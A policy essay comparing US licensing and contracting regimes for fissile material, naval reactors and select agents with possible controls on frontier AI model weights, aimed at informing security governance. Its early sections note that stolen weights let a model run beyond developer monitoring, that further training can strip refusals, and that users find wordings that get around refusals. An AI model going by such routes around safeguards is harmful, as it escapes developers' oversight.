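# Licensing private operators of fissile material, naval reactors and select agents: lessons for control of frontier AI model weights

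## What the comparison covers

In the United States, private companies hold weapons-grade uranium, build the reactors that power the Navy's submarines, and keep cultures of dangerous bacteria and viruses. The government allows this because it wants the fuel, the ships and the vaccines. In return, it imposes conditions that would be unusual in most other industries, including federal background checks on employees and inspections of plants. These arrangements raise a general question about what the state may demand of a private company that controls something the state considers dangerous. The question has come up again because AI companies now control the files that contain the most capable AI systems. Many officials and researchers think those files could do great harm in the wrong hands, yet the companies hold them under much lighter conditions.

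### Three older assets and a new one

Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses private firms to hold it. US law calls the regulated forms "special nuclear material", a class that, according to the NRC's *Special Nuclear Material* page, takes in plutonium, uranium-233, and uranium with a raised share of uranium-233 or uranium-235. Much of this is ordinary power-station fuel, which nobody could turn into a bomb without enriching it further. The strict rules concern plutonium, uranium-233 and highly enriched uranium (HEU), which contains at least 20 percent uranium-235, and they start at a fixed amount. The NRC's *Formula quantity* entry gives the sum:

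grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium) ≥ 5,000

A plant licensed to hold at least five kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (HEU), or at least two kilograms of plutonium, is a Category I facility. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fuel Fabrication* page lists two such plants, in Erwin, Tennessee, and Lynchburg, Virginia. They make fuel for the Navy and dilute HEU from old weapons programs into fuel for civilian reactors.

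Naval reactors are small pressurized-water reactors that propel submarines and aircraft carriers. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, which belongs to both the Navy and the Department of Energy, had 97 of them in operation at the end of 2024 (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2025). The state guards both the reactors, which contain weapons-usable fuel, and secret knowledge, since much of their design and manufacture is classified. The need to protect that knowledge makes the naval case closer to AI than the physical reactors alone might suggest.

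A select agent is a pathogen or toxin on a government list, which only registered organizations and approved people may hold. The list includes the anthrax bacterium, the Ebola and smallpox viruses, the poison ricin, and pathogens that infect livestock or crops. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which had 230 registered organizations at the end of 2024. Of these, 36 percent were academic institutions, 29 percent were state or local government laboratories, and only 17 percent were commercial, so the typical holder of a select agent looks rather different from an AI company or a uranium plant.

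Model weights are the numbers that an AI system learns in training. A language model answers a request by performing a very long series of arithmetical operations, and the weights determine how much each piece of information counts at each step. Training adjusts them until the answers improve. The resulting files mean nothing to a human reader, but anyone with a full copy and enough computers can run the system. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organization RAND put the size of a frontier model in the terabytes, which is large for a file but only a small part of what a disk array can hold.

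RAND defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most capable models in existence when it is developed. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines the term by potential harm instead, as a highly capable general-purpose model that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. A model doesn't become less dangerous when newer ones overtake it, so a regulator who writes rules for "frontier" models has to decide whether they should still cover it.

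### Why a copy of the weights matters

Most people who use a frontier model have no access to its weights. They send requests to the developer's computers, which run the model and return its answers. The developer can record these exchanges, close the account of a customer who asks for help with a weapon, and train the model to refuse such requests. Anderljung and colleagues noted in 2023 that hostile users kept finding wordings that got around refusals. But every exchange still passes through the developer, which can tighten the safeguards once it notices a problem.

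Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on other machines, where the developer can't monitor it or shut it off. They can also train it further, which can remove its refusals, since those came from training. RAND judged it quite feasible for someone with the weights to use the model "without restrictions or monitoring". A thief would also need computers to run the model and a description of its architecture (how the weights fit together), though it may be possible to work out the architecture from the weights.

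The costs support the same conclusion. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens, or about 750 words, from a finished model. Those prices are old, but the gap between them matters because a thief who steals the weights avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. The harm is also hard to undo. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model on application. Anderljung and colleagues recounted that users had posted the weights on several websites within a week.

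The comparison does not apply to open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. RAND left them out of its analysis because guarding one copy is pointless when others are publicly available. Any scheme to control weights therefore depends on someone first deciding that a given model should stay closed.

### Ownership, license and contract

The state has three legal ways to control a dangerous asset when private firms are involved. It can own the asset, license a private holder, or hire a private operator.

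Naval reactors are the clearest case of state ownership. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program is responsible by statute for them from research and design to disposal, and its headquarters staff makes all major technical decisions. Two private shipyards build every nuclear-powered ship in the fleet, and private manufacturers make the heavy components, but they build to the government's specifications and the Navy owns the finished reactors.

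A licensed firm holds the material itself, which would be illegal without a regulator's permission. Section 70.3 of the NRC's rules bars anyone subject to them from owning, possessing, using or transferring special nuclear material without a license that authorizes it. Registration for select agents amounts to a license. An applicant tells the Federal Select Agent Program which agents it wants, who will have access, what work they will do and where. Officials inspect the site before they issue a certificate, and they can later suspend or revoke it. The holder must normally renew the certificate at least every three years.

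Under a contract with a private operator, which Americans call "government-owned, contractor-operated", the state keeps the site and pays a firm to run it. Fluor Marine Propulsion currently runs the Navy's reactor laboratories this way. The state controls the firm mostly as its customer. BWX Technologies' *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report of a nuclear manufacturer with a share in many such contracts, describes the usual terms: five years with options for five to ten more, repayment of costs, and a fee that depends mainly on the government's yearly assessment of the work. A contractor that performs poorly can lose part of its fee and eventually the contract to run the site.

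One firm can be under several of these forms at once, and BWX Technologies is the best example. Its shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange. It owns both of the licensed Category I fuel plants, at Erwin and Lynchburg, which the NRC regulates. It makes reactors and fuel for the Navy under contract. It is also a partner in the joint ventures that run two government-owned sites in the nuclear weapons complex, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California and the Pantex plant in Texas. The US government supplied 68 percent of its revenue in 2025. Some of its contracts require it to give notice before it sells or closes a plant, and the government then has an exclusive right to negotiate a purchase. A study of the NRC license alone would miss this contractual power, as well as the control the government probably has from being the company's main customer.

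The term "state-controlled" only partly fits AI. The state produced the weapons-grade uranium and pays for the reactors, whereas companies developed frontier weights through their own research and investment, and own them. Most paying users of the models are not officials. General law applies to AI developers, and the US government began reviewing models in 2026, but that review does not amount to a license to hold the weights. The comparison is therefore between assets that the state already controlled before it let private firms handle them and an asset that was private from the start.

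### The four instruments

The state relies on much the same instruments whichever legal form it chooses. One is custody and accounting, which means knowing where the material is, who is responsible for it, and whether any is missing. A uranium plant measures what enters, leaves and remains. For pathogens, the Federal Select Agent Program keeps a national database and approves transfers in advance. In 2024 it received nine reports of losses, meaning failures to account for an agent, and no reports of thefts.

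The depth of personnel vetting varies considerably. For select agents, the FBI runs an electronic records check against a list of legal disqualifications. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval, and that year's checks identified 18 people whom the law excluded. A security clearance goes further, because the government investigates the person before finding that he or she may have access to classified information. BWX Technologies needs cleared staff for its classified naval work.

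Inspectors can visit a site or be stationed there permanently. The select agent program carried out 196 inspections in 2024, fewer than one per registered organization, whereas the naval program stations its own representatives at the laboratories, shipyards and main contractors.

Liability rules determine who pays when something goes wrong despite precautions. The state can make the operator pay, require insurance, or offer an indemnity, which is a promise to pay claims that would otherwise fall on the operator. The choice matters because a firm may refuse to enter the business if one accident could bankrupt it, but has less reason to take care if it would bear none of the losses.

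An earlier comparison, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), divided the subject differently. It examined seven American security regimes, including some in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, to find what made firms comply. It identified four elements, which were clear requirements, a way to verify them, a way to enforce them, and an agency with the authority, money and expertise to do so. Compliance suffered where any of these was weak. The list is a useful check on each instrument, since a rule that staff must pass a background check achieves little if nobody looks at the files. But the paper is about how to make firms secure, which is largely a separate question from who pays for a catastrophe.

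### How the assets differ

Instruments that suit one asset may fail on another, most likely because the assets differ in the properties shown in the table. The numbers of holders are for the United States.

| | Weapons-usable fissile material | Naval reactors | Select agents | Frontier model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical form | Metal, powder or fuel, which a plant can weigh | Heavy machinery inside a warship | Living organisms, viruses and toxins, often in small samples | Computer files, terabytes in size |
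| Ease of copying | None: more material requires more production | Very low: heavy components take 4 to 8 years each | High for organisms, which multiply; none for a toxin sample | Very high: a copy is exact and leaves the original in place |
| Number of holders | Two licensed fuel plants with one owner, besides government sites | One, the Navy | 230 organizations | A few developers for closed models; anyone for open-weight models |
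| Main customer | US government | US Navy | No single one; research, diagnosis, vaccines and drugs | Businesses and the public |
| Ways to make a substitute | Enrich uranium, or produce plutonium in a reactor | Rebuild a specialized industry | Isolate the agent from a patient, an animal or a plant | Train another model, given computers, data and methods |
| How well the harm is understood | Well: the physics is settled | Well: over 7,600 reactor-years of operation | Fairly well: known diseases, but uncertain spread | Poorly: tests are new and abilities can be unexpected |

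A thorough enough measurement of the uranium in a plant will show whether any is missing. This kind of accounting does not work for model weights, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. Pathogens may be the more instructive precedent, because a laboratory can lose a few cells from a culture and still have a full vial.

The value of guarding any one copy depends on what substitutes exist. Nature is a source of select agents that the state cannot license. In 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program received 1,484 notices from laboratories that had identified an agent in diagnostic and other testing, some of them unregistered hospital or public health laboratories. The program requires a report and tracks what happens to the sample. With AI, the other source is a competitor. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reported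 that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, and they considered those methods harder to contain than the weights. This raises the question of how long it is worth keeping a model closed.

A government that buys most of what a firm makes also has leverage over it, because the firm has a strong reason to accept the demands the government writes into the contract. An AI company with millions of other customers could refuse the contract and stay in business. Whether legislation could put the kind of pressure on AI companies that government purchasing puts on nuclear firms is partly a legal question and partly a political one.

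The last row of the table may matter most. The NRC could set its threshold at 5,000 grams because physicists knew roughly what a bomb requires. No comparable figure exists for model weights. In 2024 RAND still called the assessment of large-scale risk from AI models "a nascent field", and Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their own definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a regulator to use. They suggested training compute as a first marker, but warned that better data and methods can produce the same abilities with less compute. Mitch and colleagues found that the choice among regimes depends mainly on how dangerous one believes the models are. Someone who expects catastrophe has reason to want binding government standards, while someone with a milder view may be content with voluntary ones. In the nuclear case, the state could settle most of that argument by measurement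 before it wrote the rules, but for AI it would have to either wait or write the rules while the danger is still disputed.

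## Fissile material passes from state monopoly to private licensees, 1946 to 1964

When the U.S. Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, its members knew what a bomb could do but not what other uses atomic energy would have. They called it "a field in which unknown factors are involved" and expected to revise the law. In the meantime, they gave nearly the whole field to the state. Over the next 18 years, Congress allowed private firms first to hold fissile material and then to own it, but at each step the state kept most of its powers over the material.

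### The monopoly of 1946

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a five-member civilian body that took over the plants, laboratories and stocks of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that had built the atomic bomb. The AEC became the owner of all "fissionable material", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. Anyone who already owned some, or who lawfully made some in private research, lost title to it and received compensation. The AEC also had to own every plant that produced the material, except research facilities too small to yield enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Private persons could still mine uranium ore, but they needed a license to transfer more than trivial amounts of it.

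Applicants could borrow fissionable material from the AEC for research, medical treatment or a licensed use, but the AEC had to keep each applicant's supply below the amount needed for a weapon. It also had to recall material from anyone who ignored its safety standards or used the material for an undisclosed purpose. These rules made a private nuclear power station practically impossible. A uranium reactor turns some of its fuel into plutonium, which is also fissionable, and Congress forbade the AEC to license any activity, other than research, that produced fissionable material incidentally.

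Congress gave national defense and "the broadest possible exploitation" of the field as the monopoly's two purposes. It seems to have thought that the state was the most likely to develop atomic energy and the safest to entrust with it.

Even under the state monopoly, the AEC hired private firms to run its plants. These contractors had to accept frequent inspections, obey the AEC's security rules and get its permission before subcontracting any work. The General Accounting Office (1967), which audits the government for Congress, later reported that the AEC used this leverage to make contractors measure and record the fissile material they received, produced and removed, take physical inventories, and trace any loss to a particular part of the plant. The AEC therefore had experience of material accounting before it licensed private firms to hold the material for their own operations.

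### Possession without ownership

By 1954 the monopoly looked out of date. In a message to Congress that February, President Dwight Eisenhower recalled that a nuclear submarine had seemed doubtful in 1946 (reprinted in part in American Nuclear Society, *Eisenhower's Atomic Power for Peace*). The Navy had just launched one. When he signed the new law in August, Eisenhower also argued that private investment would eventually "relieve the taxpayer of the enormous cost" of commercial atomic energy (Eisenhower 1954, *Statement by the President*).

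Eisenhower's administration had wanted to go further. In a letter of 24 August 1954, held by the Eisenhower Foundation, Roger Jones of the Bureau of the Budget reviewed the bill for the president and included among his concerns Congress's refusal to permit private ownership of fissionable material.

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* allowed private firms to apply for licenses to hold "special nuclear material", the law's new term for fissile material, and to build and own reactors. The United States kept title to the material, an arrangement Congress declared "essential to the common defense and security". A power company could own its reactor and sell the electricity, but the government owned the enriched uranium in the core and any plutonium that formed there. The government paid the company a "fair price" for the plutonium.

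The license gave a firm only the rights to the material that its terms defined. The firm also had to hold the government harmless for any damage the material caused. Congress eased this burden in 1957 by creating an accident insurance scheme.

Congress also changed the safeguard against private bomb-making. In 1946 it had barred the AEC from supplying an applicant with enough material for a weapon. From 1954 the AEC could exceed that limit, provided that "no user will be permitted to construct an atomic weapon". The quantity limit had given some protection even if a holder was careless or dishonest, but the new rule worked only if the holder obeyed it and kept the material from everyone else.

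### Several sets of terms in one plant

A firm's obligations depended on how it obtained special nuclear material. Under section 53 of the 1954 Act, the AEC could license a firm and lease material to it. The AEC could waive the charge for research users, but it could not sell or grant material outright until 1964.

The AEC negotiated leases individually until May 1960, when it adopted a standard agreement. The lessee paid a charge for using the material and bore full financial responsibility for any it consumed or lost. It reported its transfers, losses and stocks, and kept records that the AEC could inspect. From July 1963 it also had to take a physical inventory at least once a year and do its best to keep leased material separate from other material.

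The other main route was a government contract, which let a firm process uranium without a license if it did so "under contract with and for the account of the Commission". Most such contracts with private plants were at a fixed price. The early ones generally did not make the firm pay in full for losses, and the General Accounting Office learned that their accounting terms varied considerably. In September 1962 the AEC told its field offices to use uniform terms as far as feasible. These terms resembled those of the lease, except that the contractor paid no charge for use and faced stricter rules against mixing batches. If the government reimbursed a licensee's costs instead, the local AEC office set the accounting requirements.

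These terms applied together at the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC), which owned a uranium plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. NUMEC converted uranium hexafluoride, the compound used in enrichment plants, into solid compounds for reactor fuel, and it recovered uranium from scrap. It first received leased material in December 1957 and first received material as an AEC contractor in August 1959. After that it held leased uranium for commercial work alongside uranium supplied under AEC contracts and under subcontracts with other AEC contractors. Some contract material could also fall under the license, because the exemption did not cover every case. NUMEC therefore had to meet the accounting terms of both its license and each contract. At the end of 1966 its stock contained about 1,625 kilograms of uranium-235, worth about $19.5 million.

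The rules for keeping uranium separate did not suit the way it was processed. Several of NUMEC's contracts forbade it to mix their uranium with any other, but the company told the auditors that its scrap line had to run continuously and that keeping each contract's material separate was impracticable. In its annual report for 1964, the Atomic Energy Commission (1965) announced a new supply agreement that offered a partial remedy by letting a contractor combine the inventories it held for different government contracts.

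### Information that is secret from the start

A firm that wanted to enter the nuclear business needed information as well as uranium, and Congress had made much of that information secret. The category it created in 1946, Restricted Data, took in "all data concerning" three subjects, which the 1954 Act defined as follows:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material;
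- the use of special nuclear material to produce energy.

The definition of Restricted Data excluded only data that the AEC had declassified. Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists until officials release it, a principle that lawyers call "born secret". The definition does not depend on who produced the data or who paid for the work, so as worded it covers a private physicist's calculation as fully as a report from a weapons laboratory. A history of classification on the Federation of American Scientists website describes the 1946 and 1954 Acts as the only US statutes to have set up a program for restricting the spread of information.

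Under the 1946 Act, anyone who passed on Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States could face life imprisonment or death if the jury recommended it. From 1954, anyone who made an invention useful in producing special nuclear material had to report it to the AEC, usually within 90 days, unless a patent application already described it. Nobody could patent an invention useful solely in atomic weapons.

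Applied strictly, these rules would have kept most companies out of the reactor business, because the use of special nuclear material to produce energy was a restricted subject. The AEC addressed this with access permits. Under rules still in the eCFR, a permit is available to a person who needs Restricted Data on the civil uses of atomic energy for a "business, trade or profession". Even with a permit, an employee could see the data only after federal investigators had reported on his or her "character, associations, and loyalty" and the AEC had decided that access would not endanger national security.

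Companies applied for permits partly to gain an advantage over competitors. The electronics firm Litton sought one in August 1955 so that one of its scientists could work in Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) facilities and learn early about classified material that the government might later release to industry, according to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Clair Daniel Pitts, Jr., v. United States of America* (1959). Universities also held permits. In October 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission (1956) wrote to North Carolina State College about its Access Permit No. 1122. If the AEC numbered permits in sequence, it had issued more than a thousand in about two years. The AEC reported that it informed permit holders through documents, seminars and visits to its sites.

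Private employers raised questions that the state monopoly had seldom faced. One AEC staff paper, *Processing of Aliens for AEC Clearance Under the Access Permit Program*, addressed foreign citizens who worked for permit holders. The existing policy on clearing foreigners dated from 1949, when the AEC dealt mainly with its own staff and contractors.

The permits probably soon lost much of their importance for ordinary reactor work. The AEC had declassified most of its literature on reactor technology by 1955, according to a history of the AEC in the archive of the advocacy group ICAAD. A company could then study reactors without a clearance, although weapons design remained secret.

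### The "prudent businessmen" policy of 1955

On 6 April 1955 the AEC approved part 70 of its regulations, which still governs licenses for special nuclear material. The rules dealt mainly with protecting workers and the public from radiation. Licensees had to keep records of what they received, held and transferred. The AEC considered adding separate requirements for accounting and physical security but decided against them.

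According to the General Accounting Office, the AEC concluded that financial liability and criminal penalties would adequately protect the country against unlawful diversion, meaning the removal of special nuclear material to an unauthorized holder or use. It reasoned that licensees, "as prudent businessmen", would track and protect the material because it was expensive and they had to pay for any they lost or damaged, and that criminal penalties would deter thieves. Unlawful possession or transfer carried up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. An offender who meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation could face life imprisonment or death on the jury's recommendation.

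The argument was reasonable for its time. NUMEC's uranium stock was worth an average of about $12 per gram of uranium-235, roughly ten times the official price of gold, which gave the company a financial reason to guard it. The AEC also had a duty to promote the industry it regulated, and Congress had told it to impose only the minimum necessary regulation on research and development reactors. In 1955 the AEC said it would consider other means if the policy proved inadequate.

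The AEC later required reports on transfers and stocks, with both the shipper and the receiver signing for each transfer. Its staff also surveyed plants, auditing records and checking inventory. But the surveys were mainly meant to protect the AEC's property, and the AEC gave licensees no specific standard to meet. In its guidance of January 1966, the AEC told survey teams that at a plant with financial responsibility for its material, they might tolerate lapses they would not permit at a government-owned site. Unless a team could show loss of control or a breach of contract, the plant could argue that it did not need to change anything.

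In a 1962 internal dispute, the AEC's New York field office objected that headquarters staff had criticized NUMEC's controls using standards meant for government-owned plants. The field office proposed "generally accepted business standards" instead, but the General Accounting Office knew of no such standards for special nuclear material. The AEC was relying on businesses to handle the material prudently before the new industry had established standards for doing so.

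Behind the policy lay an assumption that the AEC did not spell out, namely that the value of the material to its holder was a good measure of the harm its loss could do to the public. Suppose a firm spends *s* on protection, and *p(s)* is the chance that it still loses a batch. If *V* is what the firm must pay for the batch and *H* is the harm to society from the loss, then:

- the firm's best choice minimizes *s + p(s) × V*;
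- society's best choice minimizes *s + p(s) × H*.

The firm will choose the level of protection society wants if *V* equals *H*. If *H* is much larger than *V*, the firm will generally spend too little, however prudent it is.

The strictest US rules now begin at five kilograms of uranium-235. At the average value of NUMEC's stock, that amount was worth about $60,000 and made up about 0.3 percent of what the plant held. A sensible manager would not spend more than $60,000 to prevent such a loss, and might well regard it as ordinary waste. For the public, however, the loss of the same amount of highly enriched uranium could be a step toward a nuclear weapon.

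The financial incentive was also weak because a lessee owed the same sum for a kilogram that had settled in the pipes as for one that had been stolen. Once it had paid, it had little commercial reason to find out which had happened. Criminal law could not make up for this, because it deters thieves only if someone is likely to notice the theft, and that depended on accounts whose quality the AEC had left to the licensee. The prospect of paying for losses also offered little protection against a manager who wanted to divert the material himself.

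The AEC began to abandon the policy in 1966, after NUMEC failed to account for a significant quantity of enriched uranium. AI developers could make a similar argument, since they have strong commercial reasons to guard weights that are expensive to produce. The strength of that argument depends on how closely the company's loss from a theft matches the harm the thief could do with the copy.

### Private ownership, with conditions

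President Lyndon Johnson signed *Public Law 88-489*, the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act, on 26 August 1964. It repealed the rule that the United States owned all such material and allowed the AEC to sell it. Private ownership was optional at first, but from 1971 the AEC could supply new fuel to power reactors only by selling it, and operators' remaining leases had to end by the middle of 1973. From 1969 companies could also pay the AEC to enrich their own uranium at its plants.

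In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, Johnson (1964) called compulsory state ownership "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". The AEC, which had proposed the law in March 1963 with the industry's support, also wanted to save money. As long as the state owned the fuel, it had to finance every power reactor's stock, and the AEC estimated that this could tie up three or four billion dollars by 1980. If operators bought the fuel, electricity would cost perhaps 0.02 to 0.04 cents more per kilowatt-hour, but the AEC expected competition and the new enrichment service to offset the increase in the 1970s. It also hoped that the service would help American firms sell reactors abroad.

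The government also needed less of the material by then. In January 1964 President Johnson had announced cuts in the production of plutonium and enriched uranium after a review of long-term military and civilian requirements. The AEC did not list the reduced need among its reasons for private ownership, but it probably made it easier for the government to give up title.

Congress separated ownership from control. It amended the purposes of the 1954 Act to extend government control to material "whether owned by the Government or others". The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Development and Control of Atomic Energy* (2010), an edition of the codified law, still contains those words. The license requirement now covered owners as well as holders, and the AEC had to refuse any license it found would harm national security or create an unreasonable risk to public health and safety. The agency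 could also change the terms of existing licenses by issuing new rules.

The state could still take the material back. If Congress declared war or a national emergency, the AEC could order the recapture of material it had distributed and enter a plant to get it. The AEC could also retake material as soon as it revoked a license, and in cases of extreme importance to security or public safety, it could act before the usual legal procedures. In 1964 Congress added a general power to requisition or condemn special nuclear material for just compensation, which the state had hardly needed at home while it owned all such material.

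Other provisions governed who could control a licensee. No one could transfer a license without the AEC's written consent, whether directly or by selling the company that held it. Congress also prohibited reactor licenses for any company that the AEC had reason to believe was "owned, controlled, or dominated" by foreigners. The ban did not cover firms that only held material, which the AEC judged by the general test of harm to national security.

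The 1964 Act is good evidence that a state can give up ownership of a dangerous asset and keep extensive powers over it. However, the companies that gained title had never held the material without government conditions, and those conditions still applied when they became owners. A government that wanted comparable powers over model weights would have to impose them on existing owners.

Private ownership also weakened one of the AEC's reasons for inspecting plants, since its surveys in the 1950s and early 1960s had mainly protected government property. Lyall Johnson, an AEC official, pointed out in *AEC Regulation of Privately Owned Special Nuclear Material* (1966) that the new law affected the agency's regulatory policies and procedures as well as title to the material. Once a firm owned its uranium, the AEC would have to check its records as a regulator, and the agency's 1955 rules gave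 it few standards to enforce.

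## Naval reactors: private builders under state ownership, 1948 to 2026

While the AEC was moving toward private ownership of uranium, the government owned the Navy's reactor designs, fuel and nuclear-powered ships. Private firms helped design the reactors, made the parts and installed them. The reactors needed no operating license. Section 110 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 exempts facilities that a contractor builds or operates for the AEC's account, as well as military reactors that the president authorizes the Department of Defense to acquire. The NRC has reviewed new naval designs, but only as an adviser. The firms answer to a single government office, Naval Reactors, which is their customer, technical authority and safety regulator.

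### One office with three roles

In 1946 the Navy sent Captain Hyman Rickover and a few colleagues to the AEC's laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn reactor technology. Physicists understood the theory, but nobody had built a reactor that would fit inside a submarine. On 4 August 1948 the Navy put Rickover in charge of a new Nuclear Power Branch, and by 1949 he had an agreement with the AEC that let him run the work for both organizations.

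Rickover hired two companies to pursue different designs. Westinghouse worked on a reactor cooled by pressurized water, and General Electric on one cooled by liquid metal. The Navy took the first to sea in USS *Nautilus* in 1955 and the second in USS *Seawolf* in 1957. After operating both, the Navy chose water, which has cooled the reactors of every later American nuclear warship. Its own engineers knew enough to judge between the two contractors.

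Rickover ran the program until 1982. That February, President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 to preserve the structure Rickover had built. Under the order, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), one person directs the program in both the Navy and the Department of Energy. The director may be a civilian or a naval officer but must have a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion. The appointment needs the president's approval and lasts eight years, unless the secretaries of both departments agree to shorten or extend it. The director has direct access to both secretaries.

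The order puts the director in charge of both the technical work and "prescribing and enforcing standards and regulations" for reactor safety and radiation. The same official therefore must deliver working reactors to the fleet and decide whether they are safe.

An eight-year term, the length of two presidential terms, gives a director time to see the results of technical decisions and some protection from impatient superiors. Admirals Frank Bowman and Kirkland Donald each served the full eight years, but John Richardson left after three.

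A president can ordinarily revoke a predecessor's executive order, but Congress prevented that for this order in a defense law for fiscal year 1985. When Congress reorganized the nuclear weapons agencies in 1999, it repeated that the order would stay in force "until changed by law" (U.S. Code, 1999). In December 2025 it moved a similar provision to another part of the code. A president who wanted to give the safety role to a separate regulator would therefore need Congress to agree.

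### The private firms

Five companies do most of the work that matters for control.

| Firm | Work for the program | Who owns the site |
|---|---|---|
| Fluor Marine Propulsion | Runs the laboratories that develop reactors, test them and examine spent fuel | The government |
| Bechtel Plant Machinery | Buys major components and oversees their quality | Mainly a purchasing and engineering office |
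| BWX Technologies (BWXT) | Makes reactors, fuel and heavy components | The company |
| General Dynamics Electric Boat | Builds submarines | The company |
| HII, at Newport News | Builds submarines and aircraft carriers, and refuels the carriers | The company |

Four government shipyards share the overhaul and repair work. Together with the two private yards, they employ about 70,000 people, according to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program. The main laboratories, Bettis and Knolls, employ nearly 8,000.

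The laboratory contract is the easiest to move from one firm to another. Because the state keeps the site, most of a laboratory's staff can stay when the managing company changes. In 2018 Naval Reactors held an open competition and chose Fluor over the existing arrangement with Bechtel. It estimated the new contracts to be worth about $30 billion over ten years (Naval Reactors, 2018). The government has since extended Fluor's term to 2028. In June 2026 it added $1.03 billion of work (ExchangeMonitor, *Fluor Marine Propulsion receives $1.03 billion mod for Naval Nuclear Lab work*, 2026).

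Replacing a shipyard or a reactor manufacturer would be much harder. HII's *2025 Annual Report* describes the company as the exclusive designer and builder of nuclear-powered carriers and one of two American companies able to design and build nuclear submarines. HII also has the only prime contract for refueling carriers, which takes nearly four years per ship. BWXT, which owns the two NRC-licensed uranium plants, has supplied the nuclear fleet since the 1950s. According to its *Government Nuclear Operations*, the company makes heavy components in Ohio and Indiana and reactors in Virginia.

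The Navy can punish these companies financially, but it can hardly switch to other suppliers, and the companies have few other buyers for this work. This mutual dependence probably makes the relationship more cooperative than it would be in an open market, but it also means the government can't rely on competition to expose poor work.

The way the firms earn their profit varies too. Fluor receives a fixed fee each year, which doesn't change if the work costs more or less than estimated, according to the Department of Energy's *Solicitation, Offer and Award*. It gains no extra fee by cutting costs. Most of BWXT's government contracts reward savings, as BWXT's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* explains. The parties agree on a target cost and a fee, and later adjust the fee by a formula. In its simplest form:

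final fee = target fee + contractor's share × (target cost − actual cost)

If the contractor's share were 30 percent, a saving of $10 million would add $3 million to its fee. This is a sensible way to control spending, but it also rewards a manager for skipping an expensive test, unless someone is likely to notice.

### What the government's representatives can do

The program's on-site representatives report to headquarters, whose engineers write the detailed specifications. The representatives can therefore check the work against those specifications and get a technical ruling when they find a discrepancy. Most of their formal power comes from the contracts.

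The laboratory contract includes standard federal inspection clauses that let the government examine the work and the premises at reasonable times. The government can require the contractor to redo defective work without an additional fee. If the contractor's conduct seriously endangers workers or the public, the contracting officer, who has authority to bind the government, can order all or part of the work to stop.

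Only designated contracting officers may accept work that doesn't meet the specification, waive a requirement or change the terms. If a test shows that a component falls slightly short of its required strength, the laboratory's manager can argue that it's good enough, but neither the manager nor a sympathetic on-site inspector can accept it.

The contract backs these powers with financial penalties. Its standard clause on conditional fees divides failures in safety, or in protecting classified information, into three degrees. The contractor can lose up to 10 percent of its fee for the period for the mildest failures, and all of it for the most serious. Fluor's parent company has guaranteed its performance, and the contract names one executive at the parent company who is accountable for that performance.

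A regulator can write similar powers into a license, but a licensee can contest the regulator's orders under public law. A contractor that disputes an instruction must generally follow it while pursuing a claim. The customer can also change a design during the work if it pays for the change. This makes a contract quicker and more intrusive than most licenses, and keeps disagreements largely out of public view.

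### Who pays for an accident

The United States has promised to pay for damage from reactor accidents on its nuclear warships, partly because other countries were refusing to let the ships into port. Congress's indemnity scheme for civilian reactors did not cover warships, and by 1974 Australia, France, New Zealand, Spain and Turkey were denying entry to some or all American nuclear warships, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Enrolled Resolution S.J. Res. 248* (1974). The congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy noted that these governments did not doubt America's ability to pay. Many had laws that made nuclear operators liable without proof of fault, and they wanted an assurance from the United States on the same terms.

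The U.S. Congress (1974) made it national policy to pay claims for injury, death or property damage proven to have resulted from a nuclear incident involving a warship's reactor. Claimants need not show that the Navy was negligent. The policy excludes harm from combat or civil insurrection. In 1976 an executive order, reprinted in the U.S. Code, let the Secretary of Defense authorize payments.

Congress did not set up a fund to compensate victims. The president can use contingency money or ask Congress for an appropriation, so after a very large accident the victims would depend on a later vote. The contractors are protected separately. Fluor's laboratory contract contains a nuclear hazards indemnity, and the shipbuilders rely on similar government indemnities for their nuclear work. A firm whose defective part caused an accident could still lose fees and future work, but the state would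 pay most of the public's compensation.

### The safety record

By the end of 2024, American naval reactors had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years of operation and driven ships more than 177 million miles. The program reports that it has never had a reactor accident, or any release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. It also reports that since 1968 nobody in the program has received more than five rem of radiation in a year, the program's own limit, which became the federal limit in 1994.

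*Naval Reactors Celebrates 75 Years*, in Seapower, lists 273 reactor plants and 562 reactor cores of 33 designs among the program's totals. The program's record is therefore not just the result of luck with one design.

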